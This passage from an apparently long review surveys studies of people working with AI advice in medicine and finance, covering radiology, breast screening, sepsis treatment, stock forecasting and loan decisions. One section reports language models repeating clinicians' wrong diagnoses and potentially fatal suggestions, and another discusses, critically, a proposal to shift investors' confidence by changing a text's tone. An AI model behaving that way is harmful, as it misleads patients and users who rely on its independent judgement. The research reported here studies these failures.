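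Both teams also tested whether AI help made people a more useful check on the AI. Xu and colleagues showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where it was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28 to 38 per cent, about the same as the AI's accuracy alone. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

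The larger study found that help from AI could make people worse at catching errors. Without help, the human answer was right on 37 per cent of the items that Sonnet got wrong. This fell to 21 per cent when people saw three possible answers from the AI in random order. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the items that Sonnet got right. Breaking the task into smaller questions, most of which another AI had already answered, had a similar effect. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 81 per cent with the three answers and to 85 per cent with the smaller questions.

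Shi and colleagues did not assign people to these conditions in a way that would establish cause, so the figures are associations. The figures are still better evidence for a dominance trap than the clinical counts, because people who saw the AI's suggestions were more likely to make the same mistakes as the AI. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may have less to add than one who works alone, even if the reviewer who sees the answer scores higher overall.

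Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI would not have solved the problem. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's, so a perfect selector would have gained less by choosing between the two models than between either model and a person. Shi and colleagues suggest having people judge a case before they see any advice, or showing them only the evidence the AI has gathered. In earlier research they cite, participants relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results without its verdict.

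## Medicine: whether clinicians use good advice well

Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether professionals can use advice that is better than their own judgement. A few studies involve hundreds of specialists or tens of thousands of patients. Depending on the study, the AI advises the person who reads an X-ray, decides how many people should read a mammogram, or recommends a treatment.

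### Radiologists with an AI adviser

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several conditions and said whether these needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers only cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

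The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probability for each condition and, independently, whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI was a simple tool trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image, so the history gave radiologists information the AI lacked.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient once. A group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These two groups let the researchers see how advice changed an individual radiologist's view of the same patient.

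Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, who had the clinical history as well as the X-ray. A condition counted as present if the five gave it an average probability above 50 per cent. The main results held under several other ways of defining the correct answer.

By this standard the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, their own moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's and they took 4 per cent longer, but they were no more accurate on average. Most would have done better by copying the AI, so the experiment shows neither augmentation nor synergy. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

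The radiologists also had information that the AI lacked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' unaided ones would have scored 0.88. Together, the two sets of estimates contained the information needed for synergy, but the radiologists did not manage to use it.

Advice made no difference on average because gains and losses cancelled out. It improved readings when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when the AI was unsure. It helped radiologists who had been unsure about a patient, but those who had been confident that a condition was absent did worse with it. Even where confident advice helped, the AI alone did better than radiologists who had its advice. Where the AI was unsure, the radiologists did better than the AI.

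### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how radiologists weigh evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log-odds with advice = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds without advice)

An ideal reader would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

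Advice sometimes did harm because the radiologists treated the AI's estimate as if it were independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. Their other mistake, giving the advice too little weight, can't explain the harm on its own, because someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction.

Suppose a condition affects 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30 per cent. If the AI's estimate rests only on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and the radiologist should stay at 20 per cent. A radiologist with the weights above would instead go up to about 30 per cent, because the AI's estimate is well above the usual 10 per cent and so looks like fresh evidence of disease.

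The data fit this account. When the AI's estimate was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised their own estimates after seeing it, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what double counting would predict. In 25 per cent of readings it predicted that advice would help, and the average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22.5 per cent it predicted harm, and the error rose by 0.042. In the other 52.4 per cent it could have gone either way, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their share of readings, the three changes almost exactly cancel:

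0.251 × (−0.095) + 0.225 × 0.042 + 0.524 × 0.032 ≈ 0.002

Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from AI advice, although Vaccaro and colleagues had suggested that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own accuracy gained more. This supports Ma and colleagues' attempt to make people's confidence in their own judgment more accurate before they see any advice.

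The researchers then used their data to simulate a division of labour for detecting cloudy areas in the lungs. A rule used the AI's estimate to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with advice. If missing a diagnosis is considered very harmful, the best rule involves a radiologist in 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those the radiologist doesn't see the AI's estimate. By this calculation, the rule would do better than the AI alone and better than radiologists with or without advice, which would be synergy. Nobody tested it on working radiologists, who might read differently if they knew that certain cases had gone to the AI alone.

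Pooling may also work for open-ended diagnostic questions. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which combining human expertise with AI models gave the most accurate results. This synergy is in the combined answer, so, like the figure of 0.88, the finding doesn't show what one physician will do with advice on a screen.

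### Explanations and the order of advice

*Rams, hounds and white boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the way AI advice is presented affects the final diagnosis. Twelve specialist radiologists assessed 240 knee MRI cases, and 44 people with varying expertise read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In both groups, the AI's advice came before or after the person's first answer, with or without an explanation.

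AI support was useful overall, which is augmentation. People were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice before answering than when they answered first. With the advice first, they were also more accurate than either people or the AI alone, which is synergy. But in the knee MRI and ECG tasks that Campagner and colleagues analysed later, clinicians answered first and performed worse than the AI.

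Showing clinicians the AI's advice first does not reliably improve their decisions, however. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to overall scores. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment mostly saw the advice together with the image, and they still did not improve on average.

Explanations had no effect in some of the comparisons by Cabitza and colleagues and made diagnoses worse in others. They call this the "white-box paradox", because explaining a black-box system's output is supposed to help. One possible reason, based on Fok and Weld's argument, is that an explanation of a scan usually gives the physician no quick way to check the answer. Physicians may also count the same evidence twice. If the AI highlights a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, the radiologist may feel more certain without having learned anything.

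### Sorting mammograms by risk

Sweden's breast screening programme tested a different use of AI in a trial with real patients. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, which finds more cancers than a single reading but takes more of radiologists' time, and they are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

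Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a procedure in which the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening detected were in the highest-scoring tenth.

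The radiologists could see the AI's score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without the marks. For the riskiest 1 per cent, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI therefore automated the choice of how many radiologists read each mammogram and served as a tool for deciding whether to recall the woman. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so this was not deferral.

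*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
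| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent, and most of this follows from the rule. If nine-tenths of mammograms get one reading and one-tenth get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45 per cent.

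AI support also raised sensitivity by a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points without causing more false alarms. The trial compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it, so it shows augmentation, and the group using AI did far less work.

The effect on cancers diagnosed between screenings, which tend to be more aggressive, is less certain. Their rate was the trial's main outcome. It was 12 per cent lower with AI support, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the reduction may be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly did so.

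The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those found then or diagnosed before the next screening, which was 338 / (338 + 82) with AI support. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed before the next screening, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them earlier may still help, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But 23 of the 76 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm. Telling how many women benefited would require longer follow-up.

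The trial can't show synergy, because it didn't measure how well the AI does alone. A radiologist read every mammogram in one group, and the AI never analysed the other group's. Another Swedish study, by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues, did measure the AI alone. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the AI alone and the AI with one radiologist were each on a par with two radiologists. The AI alone found 246 cancers and two radiologists found 250, while one radiologist and the AI, reading independently, found about 4 per cent more than the two radiologists. But extra readers tend to find extra cancers, so this would be synergy only if the pair did not also raise many more false alarms than the AI alone.

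More specialised software may partly explain why AI support succeeded here when the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gained nothing. But the Swedish radiologists also had to make fewer judgements about the AI. A score of 10 automatically brought in a second reader, so they didn't have to decide how much weight to give it, and they had a simple rule to follow for the riskiest mammograms. They also formed a view of the images before they saw the marks. The trial tested all these features together, so it can't show which mattered. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

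### Treatment advice without a known right answer

Most screening mistakes eventually come to light. With sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, nobody can say afterwards whether another treatment would have worked better. Niraula and colleagues had the same problem with radiotherapy doses. Sivaraman and colleagues studied how clinicians use advice when treating sepsis.

The system used data from 18,143 past patients. It sorted patients into 750 states according to measurements such as blood pressure and, for each state, estimated which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) gave the best chance of survival. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians then each treated four simulated patients, based on real records, while thinking aloud. They treated the first patient without AI. For the next three they saw a recommendation, first as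 plain text, then with the measurements that had most influenced it, and finally with alternative treatments and how often other clinicians had chosen them.

| What the clinician did | Clinicians (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Ignored: the advice never influenced a decision | 7 |
| Negotiated: adopted some parts of a recommendation and changed or delayed others | 12 |
| Considered: either accepted a recommendation whole or set it aside | 3 |
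| Trusted: accepted at least part of every recommendation | 2 |

Half of the clinicians negotiated, accepting some parts of the advice but not others. One, for example, did not object to a small dose of a vasopressor, but planned to start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Others accepted the choice of treatment but disagreed with the amount.

The AI in these "negotiations" was a tool rather than a teammate, because it could not respond. Clinicians weighed its recommendation against their own judgment and often chose a treatment that neither they nor the AI had proposed at the start. The system's survival estimates do not apply to a treatment that follows only part of its recommendation. A measure that records only whether the clinician agreed with the AI would miss this behaviour.

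The clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it came with an explanation, but did not follow it more often. Across all three versions, they chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42 per cent of decisions, compared with 33 per cent when they hadn't seen its recommendation. Agreement was low partly because the researchers picked moments at which the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done, so it might be higher in routine cases.

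The study had no right answer to score decisions against, so it could not show augmentation or synergy. It also could not show whether clinicians who ignored the advice were under-relying on it. The clinicians had reasonable grounds to doubt the system, which had never been tested on live patients. Eleven of them said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound or a check of how the circulation responds when the patient's legs are raised, which would have been private information.

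An AI could help gather such information instead of recommending a final treatment. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024) describes SepsisLab, a system that predicts how a patient's sepsis is likely to develop, shows how uncertain the prediction is and suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Six clinicians tried a prototype and thought the approach was promising. Their feedback supports the design but does not show augmentation or synergy.

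Sivaraman and colleagues note that several hospital systems already use AI to warn staff about sepsis, and that the warnings are generally accurate but have not tended to change treatment or patients' outcomes. They suggest that a warning is of little use when clinicians already know the information or can't act on it. TREWS, the alert system associated with lower mortality when staff responded quickly, may be an exception.

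### When the AI repeats the clinician's mistake

Double counting can also start with the clinician. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 often repeated diagnoses that the physician had entered. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how widely this happens, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with a clinician's reasoning and instructions to reach its own conclusions.

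When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses contained the right one, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone. Some of that gain came from copying the clinician's list. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

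The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Experts had rated how much harm each of the misguided clinician's proposed next steps could do, and on average the models repeated 32 per cent of those that could be fatal. Lopez and colleagues reduced this to 5 per cent by running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored much of the lost accuracy.

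No physicians made decisions in these simulations, so they cannot show augmentation or synergy. But a physician who treated such an AI's agreement as a second opinion would be double counting, as the radiologists did.

### Automation bias and responsibility

Clinicians and regulators often worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight. Sivaraman and colleagues review earlier experiments in which novices relied too much on incorrect advice, while experienced clinicians often dismissed good and bad advice alike.

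In the chest X-ray experiment, which provides randomised evidence on the same question, the average radiologist had the opposite bias and gave the AI's advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect". There was little sign of a dominance trap, since these radiologists undervalued an AI that was better than most of them. Yet they became less accurate when the AI was unsure. A warning not to trust the AI too much could therefore make matters worse, because it could lead radiologists to give good advice even less weight without teaching them to recognise evidence they have already counted. The weight given to advice also varied between radiologists, and 48 per cent of them did improve with it.

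In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether making clinicians answerable for the result gets them to check AI advice properly. In an online experiment, 96 licensed physicians each diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a first answer, saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

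Only the rules about responsibility varied between the four groups of 24. The first group received no special statement, the second had full responsibility for the diagnosis, and the third shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. In the fourth, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", a reminder about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
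|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference, so this experiment gives no reason to think that blame makes people better at checking. That counts against the view that AI should remain a tool because a responsible person will then catch its errors. Fairness and redress are still reasons for someone to answer for the decision.

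Physicians given the reminder were 12.5 percentage points more accurate than those given no statement (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 20.7), or a little over one extra correct diagnosis in ten. The shared-responsibility group was 9.6 points less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that this group had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility leave part of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

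The experiment does not explain its most interesting result. Physicians in the shared and dynamic groups agreed with the AI more and changed their answers more than the others did, yet the shared group had the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group the highest. Explaining this would require knowing how often GPT-5.2 was right when physicians switched. Without the AI's own score, it is impossible to tell whether the shared group relied too much on bad advice or used good advice badly.

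Every group had the AI, so comparing the groups cannot show augmentation or synergy. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore the reminder after seeing it many times. Still, a reminder that appears when the physician and the AI disagree is easy to add, and it draws attention to the only cases where choosing between their answers can change the result.

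### Habit and loss of skill

The effect of a reminder can wear off, and clinicians' behaviour may change in other ways as they use an AI. They may come to trust it too much, learn when it is reliable, or lose skills they no longer practise. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical. Only 51 considered whether people's behaviour might change with use.

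They propose measuring four effects. Suppose, for example, that a hospital's physicians correctly diagnose 80 of 100 patients before they have ever used an AI, and 88 on the first day they have one. After a year with the AI, they correctly diagnose 84 with its help and 76 when the system is down.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of AI against never having it | 88 − 80 = +8 |
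| Habituation | A year of AI against first use | 84 − 88 = −4 |
| Global | A year of AI against never having it | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Skilling | AI removed after a year against never having it | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. An ordinary trial that gave some physicians the AI for a year and others nothing would show the gain of four patients, but not that the benefit had halved or that the physicians had become worse without help. This matters wherever people are supposed to catch the AI's errors, because their ability to do so may depend on the skill they are losing.

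To measure loss of skill, researchers have to take the AI away from people who are used to it and compare them with colleagues who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest a trial in which some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Their paper presents a method and simulations but no new results from clinics, so it doesn't show augmentation or synergy.

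The experiments described above don't show whether clinicians lose skill over years of routine AI use. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of conditions affected accuracy, which suggests that a few sessions with an AI do little damage. Most of the other experiments lasted an hour or less, so the lack of reported skill loss in them is no reassurance to hospitals.

Even the Swedish trial, which ran for 20 months, could not separate the effects. Before each session the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read mammograms with or without AI support, so the same people worked in both groups. If they had come to depend on the AI, their unaided readings would have got worse, and the trial would have overstated its benefit. The trial would have understated the benefit if the AI's marks had taught them what to look for and so improved their unaided readings. A group of radiologists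 who never used the AI during the trial could have revealed either change.

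## Finance: whether human judgement adds information the model lacks

Loan officers meet applicants and stock analysts question company managers, so both may have information that an AI lacks. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also had such information, but on average they gained nothing from combining it with AI advice. Finance is a good field for studying when this information improves decisions, because human and AI forecasts can eventually be compared with actual share prices. In laboratory studies, however, participants often see the same file as the AI. Such studies can show how people use advice, but not how much their own knowledge would improve decisions.

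### Forecasting revenue with several models

People in finance often have several models to choose from instead of one recommendation. To study how they handle this, de Santana, Galeno and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective End-User Walkthrough*, gave 25 people a system with three AI models that predicted companies' revenue. The system also had four years of financial data on 268 companies, charts, a search for comparable companies and a way to test ideas against the news. The AI was a tool, since participants could ignore any of the models. Afterwards, participants reviewed their work and explained why they had used or ignored each prediction.

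Samu and colleagues report that people were more accurate with AI support than without it, but took longer and worked harder. The gain in accuracy is augmentation, but a comparison with unaided work can't show synergy. Samu and colleagues give no figures for the size of the gain or the extra time.

The models may not have contributed much either. Many participants worked mainly from the charts and made little use of the models, which were slow, hard to find or poorly connected to the task. Confirmation bias also affected which recommendations people accepted. With three models available, an analyst can pick the one that supports an existing opinion and mistake it for independent evidence.

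### Confidence and investment advice

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked whether changing investors' confidence in their own judgement could improve their use of AI. They had 121 online participants in the UK predict whether companies' share prices would rise or fall over three days. Each person made 20 predictions from anonymised summaries (about 50 words each) of calls in which managers discussed company results.

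People first recorded a prediction and their confidence in it on a slider. They then saw the AI's prediction, randomly labelled as 51 or 80 per cent accurate, and made a final prediction. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's prediction when it differed from their own.

| Confidence in first prediction | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
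| High | 28% | 21% |
| Low | 41% | 43% |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that perfect control over people's confidence could improve joint performance by nearly 50 per cent. This figure refers to relative changes in how often people accept advice. Acceptance of correct advice would rise from 28 to 41 per cent and acceptance of wrong advice would fall from 43 to 21 per cent, each a change of about half. The effect on accuracy would be much smaller. If the AI were right in 50 of 100 disagreements, highly confident people would end up right in about 54. Making them less confident only when the AI was right would raise this to 60.

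Even that gain requires knowing when the AI is right, and a system with that information could withhold its bad advice. Lowering confidence in every case would increase acceptance of wrong advice by 22 percentage points and of correct advice by only 13, so it would help only if the AI were right in more than about 63 per cent of disagreements.

The experiment also did not test the remedy of correcting people's confidence. Takayanagi and colleagues compared decisions that people happened to make with high or low confidence, so the differences in the table are associations. They showed that simple models could predict whether someone's confidence would be high or low with 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ma and colleagues did try to correct people's confidence, using feedback on practice cases.

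One part of the experiment randomly varied the tone of each company's summary, using positive, neutral and negative versions with the same facts. People were more confident after reading the positive or negative version than after the neutral one. Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that a system could adjust the tone of a text to make investors more or less confident. But this would change their confidence without telling them anything new about the company, and an investor who discovered it would have good reason to distrust the system.

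### Discussing a loan with the AI

A loan officer might hope to find the AI's mistakes by asking it questions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 online participants ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). Each person judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Five groups saw the same recommendations with different explanations:

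- The control group saw no explanation.
- The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation, such as the facts that most influenced the AI or the smallest change to the application that would reverse its prediction.
- The menu chat group got the same explanations by choosing questions in a chat window.
- The guided chat group had a similar chat that steered them towards the facts they had called most important.
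- The GPT-4 chat group could type any question to a language model, which fetched and explained the same material.

The table uses *p* and *q* as in the earlier table of clinical studies. The times are for the whole session.

| Group | Final accuracy | Accepted the AI when only it was right (*p*) | Kept own answer when only they were right (*q*) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
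| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Menu chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Guided chat | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

None of the groups reached the AI's accuracy of 70 per cent, so there was no synergy. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Every group had the AI's advice, so comparing them can't show augmentation. Explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The GPT-4 group kept a correct answer against wrong advice in only 11 per cent of cases, significantly less often than the dashboard group. They also spent almost three times as long on the session as people with no explanation. By contrast, the clinicians in the earlier table usually kept their correct answers but often rejected good advice.

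The effect on trust was weaker than the effect on reliance. People with the dashboard or either of the simpler chats rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. Two other measures of trust showed no significant difference, and conversation did not raise trust significantly more than the dashboard did. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. The GPT-4 group fits this account, because it was worse than the groups with other explanations at identifying which facts most influenced the AI's output.

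These participants were not loan officers, and they had only the 11 facts in each file, which the AI also had. They had no extra information like the baker's hospital contract, so they could beat the AI only by interpreting those facts better in some cases. The explanations gave them little help with that.

### Language models and financial reports

More recent studies have examined whether language models can help professionals work through financial documents. In one, published in *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026), 48 professionals completed five analysis tasks using either a system that accepted questions in ordinary language or a traditional accounting system. The new system served as a tool, and expert reviewers judged the results.

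| Group (16 people each) | Time saved | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment analysts | 38% | 0.31 |
| Accountants and auditors | 52% | 0.44 |
| Financial managers and finance chiefs | 63% | 0.58 |

The specialists in analysis gained least, which suggests that the system partly replaced skills they already had. The baseline was people using older software, so the study shows that the system helped the professionals, but not whether they added anything to what the AI could have produced alone.

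A second AI can also do some of the checking. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 7,495 questions that required finding and combining figures in financial reports. A stronger model, GPT-6-luna, looked for errors and guided revisions. Accuracy rose from 54 per cent in the first round to 78 per cent in the second and 89 per cent in the tenth. About one in nine answers was still wrong after the tenth round, so a company would have to decide which ones to release without human review. Because the documents contained all the information needed, a human reviewer would mostly be catching mistakes, whereas people have more to offer when the documents leave something out.

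### Stock analysts and an AI analyst

Researchers can test whether professionals have information a model lacks by adding their forecasts to the model's inputs and checking whether its predictions improve. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) did this with stock analysts, who predict share prices 12 months ahead. The data covered 948,054 forecasts for 6,190 companies by 11,341 analysts.

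The researchers first built an "AI analyst" that combined three machine-learning models. It used public information available just before each analyst's forecast, including company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures, but no analysts' forecasts. Between 2001 and 2018, its forecast was closer to the actual price than the analyst's in about 56 per cent of cases. The small group of analysts who had ranked in the top half of their profession in each of the previous five years did almost exactly as well as the AI.

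The researchers then gave the model the analysts' forecasts, along with details such as the analysts' experience and past errors. This combined model was more accurate than the analysts in 57.8 per cent of cases and more accurate than the AI alone in 55.8 per cent. The advantage over the AI alone is modest, but it means the analysts' forecasts contained useful information that the AI had not extracted from public sources. The combined model did better than the AI alone in 16 of the 18 years.

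The combined model also avoided 76 per cent of the analysts' extreme errors and 32 per cent of the AI's. Cao and colleagues counted an error as extreme if it was larger than 90 per cent of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. For a lender or investor who could not survive a very large loss, avoiding extreme errors may matter more than a small gain in average accuracy.

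This is synergy, but the interaction was unusual because the analysts made their forecasts without seeing this AI's, and the model then weighted each forecast. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), an article by the researchers, presents the result as support for a "hybrid" analyst who combines personal knowledge with AI output. However, the study did not test whether an analyst who saw the AI's forecast would combine the two as well as the model did, and the radiologists' experience gives reason to doubt it.

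The closest evidence on analysts who use AI comes from new types of data that need machine learning to process, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. When such data became available for a company, the analysts who covered it improved relative to the AI model. The gains were concentrated at brokerage firms that had hired people with AI skills. This is consistent with analysts using AI well, but the new information could also have helped them even if they hadn't changed how they worked with AI.

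In data on 47 stock markets from 1985 to 2024, Ye finds that analysts still forecast short-term company earnings better than machines, although their lead has narrowed. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding because they tested forecasts of share prices instead. They chose share prices partly because managers have some control over reported earnings, and analysts' forecasts may influence what managers report. If managers try to meet those forecasts, analysts will look more accurate for reasons unrelated to insight.

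The two studies also differ on what happens when companies publish more. Cao and colleagues found that the AI had a greater advantage over analysts when a company made more disclosures. Ye found that machines beat analysts less often after countries adopted international accounting standards, which made company accounts more detailed and easier to compare. Ye's explanation is that analysts are better at working out what the richer accounts imply for a company's value. The results may differ because machines benefit more from additional text than from better accounts, and analysts the reverse, but neither study settles this.

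### When discretion pays

A bank could apply the same test to its loan officers by checking whether, among applicants the model rates as equally risky, those the officer rates highly repay more often. If they do, the officer has useful information the model lacks, and letting them override the model can improve lending decisions, provided they do so only where that information justifies it. Otherwise, overrides can only add noise.

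Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $4,000 on each default. Lending to someone with a probability *d* of default is profitable on average if:

(1 − *d*) × 1,000 > *d* × 4,000

This is true when *d* is below 20 per cent, the limit the bank's managers set. Suppose 100 applicants, including the baker, each have an estimated risk of 30 per cent. The model refuses them all, and its estimate is right for the group, because 30 of them would default. But an officer knows that 40 of them have signed contracts like the baker's. Only 6 of those 40 would default, compared with 24 of the other 60.

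| Whom the officer approves | Repay | Default | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as the model recommends | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| The 40 with contracts | 34 | 6 | +$10,000 |
| Those 40, and 20 others who made a good impression | 46 | 14 | −$10,000 |
| 40 chosen at random | 28 | 12 | −$20,000 |

The third row shows the case where making a good impression has nothing to do with repaying a loan. The officer has the same private information as in the second row. Most of the overrides are justified, but twenty poor ones are enough to turn a profit into a loss.

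The study of stock analysts suggests another arrangement, in which the officer supplies the information and the model weights it. The officer would record the contract, or a rating of the applicant, before the model made its estimate. This would prevent the officer from giving the contract too much weight. However, officers who wanted to help an applicant might inflate their ratings, and the bank could estimate how much weight a rating deserves only from loans whose outcomes it had seen.

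### The selective-labels problem

A share forecast can be checked against the price a year later, whether or not anyone followed it, but a bank sees repayment only for the loans it granted. Researchers call the bank's missing outcomes a *selective-labels problem*, because the "labels", or known outcomes, exist only for cases selected by an earlier decision.

In the example, suppose the officer approves the 40 applicants with contracts and refuses the other 60. The bank's records will show 40 loans to people whose estimated risk was 30 per cent, but only 6 defaults, a rate of 15 per cent. A manager could easily conclude that the model exaggerates the risk and start approving everyone with a similar score. Of the next 100 such applicants, 30 would default and the bank would lose $50,000. The manager would be misled because the records omit the 60 refused applicants, 24 of whom would have defaulted.

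The mistake can also get into the model. If the bank retrains it on these loans without recording the contracts, the new model will estimate a 15 per cent risk for files like the baker's. That lower estimate reflects the officer's private information about the contracts, but the model will also apply it to businesses without them.

The same problem makes it hard to judge an officer's refusals. If an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, the bank will never know whether that person would have repaid. It can count the officer's bad approvals but not the needless refusals, so an officer worried about their record has a reason to be too strict.

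One solution is to approve a few refused applicants at random. If the bank lent to 10 of the 60, it could expect 4 to default, at a net cost of $10,000. That would cancel the gain from the officer's good overrides in this group, though the bank could apply what it learned to many later applicants.

A cheaper approach is to choose at random the applications on which officers may override the model, then compare profit per application, counting refused applications as zero. The bank wouldn't need to know what would have happened to the people it refused, because it would be comparing two complete ways of making decisions. Comparing default rates among approved loans would not work, because officers with discretion would approve different people.

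### Unusual companies and market shocks

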